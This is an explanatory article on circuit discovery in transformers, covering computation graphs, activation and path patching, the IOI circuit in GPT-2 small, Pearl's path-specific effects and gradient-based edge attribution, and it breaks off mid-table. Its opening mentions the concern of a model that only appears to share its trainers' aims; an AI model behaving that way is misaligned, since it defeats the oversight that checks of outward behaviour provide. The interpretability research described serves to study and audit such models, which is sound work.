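# Finding the circuits behind a model's behaviour by identifying paths in its computation graph

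## How a neural network becomes a graph of paths

Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a trained neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what networks do by working out their internal computations, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers draw the transformer as a graph, with its components as nodes and the signals between them as arrows, then look for a small part of the graph, called a circuit, that accounts for the behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, argues that safety measures based on outward behaviour can fail against subtler problems,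 such as a model that only appears to share its trainers' aims.

A behaviour here consists of a set of inputs, the outputs that matter, and a metric, which is a single number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found that several earlier circuit studies followed the same procedure. The researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and then run repeated experiments to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need.

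The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary". A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a higher logit means a higher probability. The metric for IOI is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because words other than the two names also received some of the probability. The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two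 names.

Other behaviours need other metrics. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and researchers measure this behaviour as the probability of the possible years minus that of the impossible ones. Anchoring is the influence of a number in the prompt, the anchor, on the model's answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) measures it as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the anchor.

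### Heads, MLPs and the running sum

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector at each position then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds another vector to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. When the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the head adds a transformed version of the earlier position's value to the stream at the later position. The strengths of these matches form the head's attention pattern. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies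 by a second matrix.

No component overwrites the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact. Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as a block, with their results stacked together and then multiplied by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same computation as a set of independent heads, each adding its own output. So the stream after any layer is a plain sum:

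stream after layer n = embedding + outputs of all heads in layers 1 to n + outputs of all MLPs in layers 1 to n

At the end of GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms. A head in the tenth layer receives a sum of 118 terms, the embedding plus thirteen outputs from each of the nine layers below. Because each earlier component has its own term in that sum, we can draw an arrow from it directly to the head, even across many layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the strength of such a connection with "virtual weights", which are the output matrix of the earlier component multiplied by the input matrix of the later one.

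Layer normalisation complicates this slightly, because the model rescales the stream to a standard size before each component takes its input. For a fixed input, this is close to multiplying by a constant. Analysts can fold that constant into the neighbouring weights, and most then ignore it. But the constant depends on the whole sum, so changing one term slightly alters the weight of all the others.

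### Nodes, edges and paths

The nodes of the computation graph are the model's components, here attention heads and MLPs, plus one node for the input and one for the output. An edge carries one component's output to another's input. All edges run forward, so the graph has no cycles. A path is a chain of edges, and a complete path runs from the input to the output. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims is responsible for a stated behaviour on a stated set of inputs.

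The number of edges is manageable. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small, with three edges into each head from every earlier component, one each for the query, key and value. Counting only one edge per pair of components reduces the total to 11,611.

Researchers can draw the arrows in more than one way. The model keeps only one running total and never computes a separate signal from layer 2 to layer 9. Conmy and colleagues point out that a graph must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement does not settle which nodes to connect. That choice determines whether an effect counts as direct or as passing through another node.

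### Multiplying out a transformer

Elhage and colleagues found a case where paths are more than lines on a diagram. They took a transformer with one layer and no MLPs, and held each head's attention pattern fixed. Every step is then linear. Write E for the embedding, U for the final step that produces logits (the unembedding), and H1 to H12 for twelve heads. The model is a product, and the product multiplies out:

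U (1 + H1 + … + H12) E = UE + U H1 E + … + U H12 E

Each term on the right is one complete path. The first goes from the embedding to the logits without passing through any head. It can use only the current token, so it can only supply statistics about which tokens tend to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms passes through one head, which can bring in a single earlier token. With a second layer of twelve heads, the same algebra gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms: the direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 through a head in each layer.

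The path expansion is exact only under its assumptions, one of which is that attention patterns are fixed. In a real model, a head in the first layer can alter the queries or keys of a head in the second, and so change where the second head takes its information from. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this interaction mattered most. An early head changed the keys of later heads, which they called induction heads, so that these could find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever had followed it. The 144 two-head terms in the expansion of the logits contributed little, and studying them alone would not have revealed this mechanism. MLPs are a bigger obstacle to the expansion, because a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into a sum of functions.

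### Patching and the IOI circuit

For a full transformer, researchers usually establish what a node or edge does by experiment. The basic tool is patching, which needs a clean input that shows the behaviour and a closely matched corrupted input that does not. For IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template and put in three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as three runs of the model. The experimenter first runs the model on the clean input and then on the corrupted input, saving the components' outputs, called activations, each time. The third run repeats one of these inputs, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with its value from the run on the other input, lets everything downstream recompute, and measures the change in the metric.

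Patching an edge works the same way, but it replaces the sender's output for only one receiver, while all others still get the clean version. The receiver's input is a sum, so the experimenter can subtract the sender's clean term from it and add the corrupted term.

Ablation, a related operation, removes a component's contribution altogether. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average output as a constant, so they replaced the output with its mean over the three-name sentences instead. Conmy and colleagues preferred to substitute the value from a specific corrupted input, because they argued that zeros and means both push the model too far from the states it would actually reach.

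With these tools Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find a circuit of 26 heads in 7 groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on to the name mover heads and steer their attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. One important path therefore runs from the second "John" through a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head to the logits. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the right answer's logit, and backup name movers take over the copying only when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones.

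Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, and treated a route from one head to another as direct even if it passed through MLPs. Their circuit therefore leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all without those above the first layer.

IOI has nevertheless remained the usual first test for new methods, mostly because results can be compared with a circuit found by hand. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) validated a path-based search on it, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* still used it in September 2026. GPT-2 small also remains in use. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to prune edges from the model's graph. The model is tiny by current standards, so success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. The search in *IPE* did well on GPT-2 small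 but much worse on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers.

### How finely to divide the network

The same network can be represented by many graphs, depending on what counts as a node. Heads and MLPs are a common choice, but a coarser graph can use whole layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the shortest sequence of layers that still lets a model recall a fact about a named entity. To test the sequence 4, 8, the experimenter feeds the clean embedding of the name into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 into layer 8. The layers in between get activations from a different prompt.

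The graph can be made finer by separating each attention head's query, key and value inputs. Much of the explanation of the IOI circuit depends on this distinction, since the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries but not their values. The separation also adds edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) draws a small transformer with 15 edges, which become 23 once the query and key computations have their own nodes. Some methods avoid this growth by not ranking edges. *APP* (2025), which uses pruning to speed up path patching, looks for important components and leaves the connections between them to other work.

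Analysts can also give each component a separate node at every token position, as Wang and colleagues did. Their 26 heads make up 1.1% of all head-and-position pairs. Separating positions can change which circuit a method finds, as a later section describes.

Graphs of single neurons can show effects that coarser graphs hide. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was strongly active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". When they added up the contributions of the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score, they found large positive and large negative totals that nearly cancelled. Someone analysing only nodes would probably have dismissed the neuron.

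A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers use learned features as nodes instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that ideally corresponds to one concept. Attribution graphs, covered below, use these features.

### Why nobody lists the paths

Edges number in the tens of thousands, but paths are another matter. Consider a path climbing through GPT-2 small. At each layer it can go through one of the twelve heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options. It can then go through the MLP or skip it, which makes 2. Each layer thus multiplies the number of paths by 26, and twelve layers give 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16. At a million paths per second, testing them all would take around three thousand years. Finer graphs are far worse:

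| Network and choice of nodes | Edges | Complete paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heads and MLPs | 11,611 | 9.5 × 10^16 |
| GPT-2 small, separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Liu and colleagues' largest MLP, 12 layers of 128 neurons | about 281,000 | about 10^28 |

These counts combine all token positions, and counting each position separately would make them even larger. Practical methods have to either score edges and build a circuit from them, or search for strong paths without examining the rest.

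### Do the long paths matter?

Most of those paths may not be worth examining. The classic evidence comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied networks with the same additive structure as a transformer. A signal can enter or skip each block, so a network of n blocks has 2^n paths. Their main example had 54 blocks. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95% of its paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

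Veit and colleagues then measured how much gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, comes back along paths of each length. They sampled paths by sending the gradient through k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with k. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, which kept path lengths roughly within this range. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

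They also deleted blocks from the trained network. Deleting any one block removes half the paths, yet in most cases this had no noticeable effect. In a conventional network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. After ten blocks were deleted from the residual network, leaving about one path in a thousand, the error was still only around 20%.

The gradient result concerns which paths drive learning, averaged over many images, so a particular behaviour of a trained language model could still depend on a long path. The IOI circuit does have short paths, with chains of three or four heads in a twelve-layer model, though the chains would be longer if the MLPs were counted. Brunello and colleagues build the assumption that short paths are enough into their search, which extends a path only while its measured effect stays above a threshold.

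Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, have since made the picture of many paths more mathematically rigorous. They expand a residual network into a series with one term for the input passing straight through, one for each block, one for each pair of blocks, and so on, giving 2^n terms for n blocks. They also note that the analogy with a collection of separate networks is inexact, because the paths share their weights. The term for a pair of blocks uses the second block's derivative, a straight-line approximation to what the block does, instead of applying the second block itself to the output of the first.

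### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network with two blocks shows why that matters, and later sections reuse it. Its input x is a single number.

- The first block computes f0(x) = 2x.
- The stream after it is A = f0(x) + x, which equals 3x.
- The second block computes f1(A) = max(0, A − 4), so it gives zero until A passes 4.
- The output is f1(A) + A.

The graph has six edges and four complete paths:

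1. x → output
2. x → f0 → output
3. x → f1 → output
4. x → f0 → f1 → output

Suppose x = 2. The first block contributes 4 and the skip connection contributes 2, so A is 6. The second block, f1, then adds 2, making the output 8. Paths 1 and 2 account for 2 and 4 of the output. The remaining 2 comes from f1, which received 2 along path 3 and 4 along path 4. Neither input alone is above the threshold, so f1 would have given zero for either one. A Taylor series around the input doesn't recover the missing 2, because f1 is flat at 2 and the series gives 6 instead of 8. The graph shows that two paths meet at f1, but not how to divide its output between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) addresses this by giving each path its own copy of the input, so that an experimenter can change what travels along one path while holding the others fixed. This is the idea behind path-specific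 effects.

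## What it means for a path to carry a behaviour

Researchers in causal inference defined the effect of a single path before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. A standard example is the birth-control pill. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which raises the same risk. These effects oppose each other, so the pill's total effect on thrombosis could be zero even though both paths are active. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* defines the effect along one path as, roughly, how much the outcome would change if a change in the cause travelled along that path only.

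### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of the pill is easy to define: hold pregnancy fixed and change the pill. The indirect effect is harder, because no variable sits on the direct arrow from pill to thrombosis that an experimenter could hold fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, solved this by letting different arrows out of the same cause carry different values. Write x* for the reference value of the cause (no pill), x for the new value (pill), Z(x) for the value that the intermediate variable takes under x, and Y for the outcome. Then:

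total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

For the direct effect, a woman takes the pill, but her pregnancy status stays as it would have been without it. For the indirect effect, she doesn't take the pill, but her pregnancy status is what it would have been if she had.

Pearl then extended this to any set of arrows. The experimenter picks a subgraph. Every variable receives its current inputs along the arrows in the subgraph and reference values along all the others. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the cause moves from x* to x in this modified system. In Pearl's worked example, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the path X → Z → W → Y, the equations become:

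z = f_Z(x)

w = f_W(z, x*)

y = f_Y(z*, w), where z* = f_Z(x*)

The variable Z now has two values at once, a new one for W and an old one for Y. Nobody can observe this combination in people, since a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Causal-inference researchers call a variable in Z's position a recanting witness. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) notes that a recanting witness can make a path-specific effect impossible to recover from data even when the causal graph is known. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) suggests that some units, such as logic gates in a digital circuit, might allow such conflicting observations.

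Researchers can run a neural network on exactly the same input as often as they like, save every intermediate value, and feed any component any combination of the saved values. They can therefore compute the path-specific effect directly for a given pair of inputs.

### One copy of the input for each path

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues turned Pearl's definition into a test. A hypothesis is a list of paths that supposedly matter for a behaviour on a given set of inputs. The test changes the input to all the other paths and measures how much the output changes. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

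Corrupting a single path is difficult when it shares components with other paths. In the toy network from the previous section, the output of f0 goes both to f1 and directly to the final sum. Corrupting only the path x → f0 → f1 → output requires f0 to send a corrupted value to f1 and a clean value to the final sum, which makes f0 a recanting witness.

The solution of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is to make copies. Wherever one component feeds several receivers, they give each receiver its own copy of that component and of everything below it. They repeat this until no two receivers share anything. The graph is then a tree, and it has exactly one copy of the input for each complete path. For the toy network this amounts to writing out the whole equation and giving each x its own label, numbered here in the order in which the previous section listed the paths:

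output = f1(f0(x4) + x3) + f0(x2) + x1

When all four places hold the same number, this is the original network. To test a hypothesis, the experimenter puts the clean input (the "reference") into the important paths and the corrupted input (the "counterfactual") into the rest. This is Pearl's path-specific effect, but the setup is slightly confusing because the paths that transmit the change are the ones hypothesized to be unimportant.

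All the unimportant paths get the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue for this over sampling a separate input for each path. In their example, three components compute the same function and the next component takes the mean of their outputs. With a shared counterfactual, the mean is a value that a real input would produce, whereas separate ones give a blend that may be unlike anything the next component normally receives. Sharing also handles cancelling paths sensibly. If one path carries x and another carries roughly −x, each seems important alone, but the pair contributes almost nothing. In practice, sharing also lets software compute a repeated term once and store it.

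### Scoring a hypothesis

Let G(x) be the network's output on input x, and let G_H(r, c) be the output when the important paths get the reference input r and the others get the counterfactual c. Let δ be some measure of the difference between two outputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define:

average unexplained effect (AUE) = average of δ(G(r), G_H(r, c))

average total effect (ATE) = average of δ(G(r), G(c))

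proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

The averages are over many pairs of inputs. A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100%, and one that includes none scores 0%. A score can be negative, because a badly chosen set of paths can push the output further from the original output than corrupting every path would.

Suppose the toy network's clean input is 2, its corrupted input is 0, and δ is the absolute difference. The output goes from 8 to 0, so the total effect is 8. If the hypothesis names only the two paths that avoid f1, the patched output is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, which leaves 2 unexplained and gives a score of 75%. Adding either path through f1 leaves the score at 75%, because f1 still doesn't get enough input to pass its threshold. Adding both raises it to 100%. A researcher who tested these paths one at a time would conclude that neither was worth including.

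The AUE takes the difference on each input and then averages the differences. If the experimenter instead averages the outputs before taking the difference, errors in opposite directions cancel and a poor hypothesis can look good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the score Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit has this weakness.

Sometimes cancellation is useful, though. Suppose the behaviour is answering which of two animals is bigger, and the prompts are paired with matching ones that ask which is smaller. A component that favours the more common animal name helps on one prompt in a pair and hurts on the other. Averaging first removes it and leaves the components that deal with size.

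### The toy network, one path at a time

The same equation gives the effect of each path separately. To measure a path's effect, the experimenter can start from the clean run and corrupt that path, or start from the corrupted run and restore it.

| Path | Output with only this path corrupted | Fall from 8 | Rise from 0 with only this path restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → output | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| x → f0 → output | 4 | 4 | 4 |
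| x → f1 → output | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the four effects | | 10 | 6 |

Neither column adds up to the true total of 8, because of f1. In the clean run, f1 adds 2 only because its two inputs together exceed the threshold of 4. Corrupting either path lowers f1's total input to 4 or less, which removes the whole 2. Both paths get credit for the same 2 units, so the sum is 2 too high. In the corrupted run, restoring one path gives f1 an input of 2 or 4, which isn't enough to produce any output. Neither path gets credit, so the sum is 2 too low.

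In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the two procedures noising and denoising. Noising tests whether something is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Here f1 behaves like an AND gate, a case discussed again in the section on testing circuits.

Pearl had already proved a general version of this. The total effect of moving from x* to x equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of the reverse move. In the toy network, restoring f0 alone raises the output by 4, and corrupting everything except f0 in the clean run lowers it by 4, so the total effect is 4 − (−4) = 8. In linear systems, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so direct and indirect effects measured in the same direction add up to the total effect.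 This isn't guaranteed in nonlinear systems.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the missing piece, which they call the interaction. It takes four runs to compute:

interaction = (clean run) − (corrupted run with the component restored) − (clean run with the component corrupted) + (corrupted run)

For f0, the interaction is 8 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. This is the difference between how much corrupting f0 lowers the output (6) and how much restoring it raises the output (4). The interaction is provably zero if everything downstream is linear (apart from a constant) over the range that the four runs cover. Otherwise, its size depends on how far the component moves, how far the signals that go around it move, and how sharply the downstream function curves. The transformer architecture doesn't avoid this issue, because the residual stream carries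 information around every component.

Noising and denoising can give very different results in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by importance for IOI, once with each method. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence just swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

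The effects of individual heads show why. Restoring head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), a name mover, in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.29. In contrast, the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all rank among the 26 most important heads under noising, but their effects under denoising are close to zero. Like the two paths into f1, these nine heads only have an effect when other parts of the network are also in their clean state.

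The effects of corrupting groups of heads don't add up either. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone did. So the contribution of the 118 heads depends on the state of the circuit. They help the model while the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

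A better formula for patching couldn't fix this, because any division of f1's output between its two paths is a convention.

### Patching a node, an edge or a path

Patching can act on a node, an edge or a path. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that interventions on nodes are a special case of interventions on edges, which are a special case of interventions on paths. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states that patching a node is the same as patching every edge that leaves it.

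In the toy network, corrupting the node f0 changes two paths and lowers the output by 6. Corrupting only the edge from f0 to f1 changes one path and lowers the output by 2. Corrupting the edge from f1 to the output changes both paths through f1 and also lowers the output by 2.

In a network this small, an edge often belongs to only one or two complete paths. In GPT-2 small, it can belong to trillions. For example, by the counting in the previous section, 26^5 routes lead from the input to a head in the sixth layer, and 2 × 26^4 lead from a head in the eighth layer to the output. An edge from the first head to the second therefore belongs to about 11 trillion complete paths, and patching it affects all of them.

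Patching edges can still distinguish cases that patching nodes can't. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component A that influences an output C, with a component B in between. A may act on C only through B, or it may act on C directly while B takes in A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching the direct connection from A to C tells these cases apart, because it has an effect only in the second.

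Researchers use "path patching" for several of these operations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it for changing any chosen set of complete paths, and Barez and colleagues use it for patching a single edge. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term, meant something in between.

### From a sender to a receiver

The procedure of Wang and colleagues starts with a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

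1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the activations.
2. Run it on the clean sentence and save those too.
3. Run it on the clean sentence again, but give the sender its corrupted output. Freeze every other head at its clean output, and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record what each receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the clean sentence once more, put the recorded values into the receivers, and let everything after them recompute. The change in the logit difference is the effect.

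Freezing the heads in the third run stops the change from reaching the receiver through another head. The MLPs stay unfrozen, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct.

Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They began with the final residual stream as the receiver. Corrupting the direct route from heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, so they called these heads name movers. Corrupting the route from 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large increase, so they called these negative name movers. Next they used the name movers' queries as receivers and found four S-inhibition heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four routes together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then used the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, and continued in this way back towards the input.

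Each of these steps isolates the connection between two heads, but not a complete path. The sender's corrupted output reflects every route into the sender, and the change in the receiver spreads along every route out of it. A strong link from head A to head B and another from B to head C therefore don't quite prove that one signal travels from A through B to C. B could use one part of A's output but pass something else to C.

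Without freezing, the measurement is broader still, because it includes every route from the sender to the receiver, through any components in between. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately omits the freezing and calls the result a total effect. A high score therefore does not establish that the two heads communicate directly.

### Changing one path alone

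Brunello and colleagues wanted the effect of a single complete path without building the copied graph. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), follows a change along the path from node to node. For a path a → b → c → output, with clean input x and corrupted input x′, the changes are:

Δa = a(x′) − a(x)

Δb = b(input of b + Δa) − b(input of b)

Δc = c(input of c + Δb) − c(input of c)

Here "input of b" means everything that b receives in the clean run. Each change goes only to the next node on the path, and every other component keeps its clean value. The method then adds the last change to the final residual stream and computes the new logits. The experimenter can remove the path instead of corrupting it by starting with Δa = −a(x).

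For the longest path in the toy network, the change in x is 0 − 2 = −2. The change in f0 is f0(0) − f0(2) = −4. The input of f1 falls from 6 to 2, so its output changes by f1(2) − f1(6) = −2. The final output therefore falls by 2, which matches the table above. For a single path, the recursion always gives the same answer as corrupting one input in the copied graph.

It also takes little compute, since only the nodes on the path have to run again. The compute needed for a whole analysis depends on how many paths the search examines, which a later section covers. But IPE has the same double counting problem described above. Both paths through f1 get a score of 2, and the experimenter can't tell from the scores alone that they refer to the same 2 units of output. Finding that out requires changing both paths together.

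### Testing the induction-head explanation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried out their framework on induction heads. The standard account of these heads comes from Elhage and colleagues. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, an induction head copies "athan", which it can find because a previous token head has marked that "N" came just before it.

They used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on text from the web. From the attention patterns they picked out one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The test data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts the model had not seen in training, and the counterfactual inputs were other random texts from the same set. For δ they used the absolute difference in loss, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token.

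Under every hypothesis, all the paths that avoid the two induction heads were important. A score of 0% therefore means that the hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means that the loss stays the same on every token.

The standard account makes a claim about each input of an induction head. The value should depend only on the token that the head copies, and the query only on the current token, both straight from the embedding. The key should depend only on the previous token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the three claims separately and together, and then added paths in three rounds:

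| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adding routes through first-layer heads at the same position | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Adding a window of three recent tokens to queries and keys | | | | 55.2% |
| Adding keys that depend on the repeated token itself | | | | 73.5% |

The standard account explained less than a third of what the induction heads do. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, so their output contains another version of the current token, which the induction heads could use alongside the embedding. Including this in the account was the first addition, and it helped a lot with values and queries but hardly at all with keys.

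The poor result for keys suggested that tokens further back mattered. One first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, so the model may be matching a short sequence instead of a single token. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens.

For the last round, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the text, such as "Newport". They proposed that one of the two induction heads also does something simpler, which they called parroting. It raises the probability of certain tokens simply because they have occurred before. Consistent with this, the existing hypothesis left a larger share of the effect unexplained on less common tokens that repeat an earlier one (0.777 of 1.444) than on tokens where induction helps (0.219 of 0.907). Adding the paths that parroting needs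 brought the total explained to 73.5%.

Some of this rise is expected, because each round added paths and a hypothesis that included every path would score 100% by definition. The researchers also chose the additions after studying the same model's attention patterns and errors. Which additions helped and which didn't is more informative, because it pointed to two mechanisms missing from the standard account. Over a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, even in a model with only sixteen heads.

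### Sufficient paths and missing ones

A score also depends on the inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this when they looked for the heads that use the value of the first number in prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 tends to continue with a larger number. When they added random noise to the input of head 5.6 in GPT-2 small, the model's probability of continuing with any number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they gave the head a different number instead, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps to recognise that a number is present, whatever its value. Since every counterfactual input also contained a number, path patching left this head out, as intended. If some of the inputs had contained no number, the head might well have counted as important.

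The test also can't prove a hypothesis, since that would mean trying every possible input. An average over a sample can miss rare inputs on which the hypothesis fails badly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect when rare failures matter. The largest model they studied had 1.5 billion parameters, and they left open whether the method would scale to the biggest models.

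The most important limit is that the score measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient, but gives little evidence that the list is complete. Suppose five identical components vote on an answer and the majority wins. If an experimenter keeps three of them clean and corrupts the other two, the output never changes. The hypothesis that only those three matter scores 100%, although the network uses all five. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect a milder version of this redundancy in real networks, where several overlapping rules of thumb feed into a function that levels off. Once most of them agree, the rest make little difference to the output. When two hypotheses have the same score, they prefer the shorter one by default, which here is the one with three components. But someone trying to switch the behaviour off would need to know about all five.

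## Estimating edge and path effects with gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every edge and every pair of inputs. With 100 pairs of sentences, testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take more than three million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run is slower. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each intermediate value, and a single backward pass, a procedure used to train networks, computes all of them. An analyst can use these gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge without patching any of them.

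### One backward pass for all edges

Neel Nanda proposed this shortcut in 2023 and called it attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge of the computation graph, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). They treat the metric as a function of the signal on one edge, and replace that function with a straight line that touches it at the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

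metric with the edge corrupted ≈ metric on the clean run + (corrupted signal − clean signal) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the signal)

The signals are vectors, so the dot stands for a dot product. The last term is the edge's attribution score.

Two forward passes, one on each input, give the change in every sender's output. The gradients look harder to get, because each edge needs its own. But a receiver's input is the sum of the signals on its incoming edges, so a small nudge has the same effect whichever edge it arrives on. All the edges into a receiver therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass on the clean run computes it for every receiver:

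EAP score of the edge u → v = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient at v's input)

In the toy network, changing the input from its clean value of 2 to its corrupted value of 0 changes the output of f0 from 4 to 0. For the edge from f0 to f1, EAP predicts that the final output will fall by 4, because f1 is above its threshold on the clean run and has a slope of 1 there. Exact patching lowers the final output by only 2, which is all that f1 was adding. For the edge from f0 straight to the output, EAP correctly predicts a fall of 4, since nothing nonlinear follows. EAP uses the actual change in the sender's output, even when nonlinear steps produced it, and approximates only the effect of that change on later steps.

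The method also needs a metric whose gradient is not zero on the clean run. Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. On the clean run this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

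### Scores for the toy network's four paths

We can score a whole path by multiplying together the slopes along it and the change in the input. For the longest path in the toy network, the slopes are 2 for f0, 1 for f1 on the clean run, and 1 for the final sum. The input changes by 2, so the score is 4. On the corrupted run, f1 is below its threshold, so its slope and the path's score are both 0. The last column of the table uses the average slope of f1 as the input moves from 0 to 2. f1 switches on when x passes 4/3, so its slope is 1 for the last third of the way and averages 1/3.

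| Path | Gradients at the clean input | Gradients at the corrupted input | Gradients averaged along the line |
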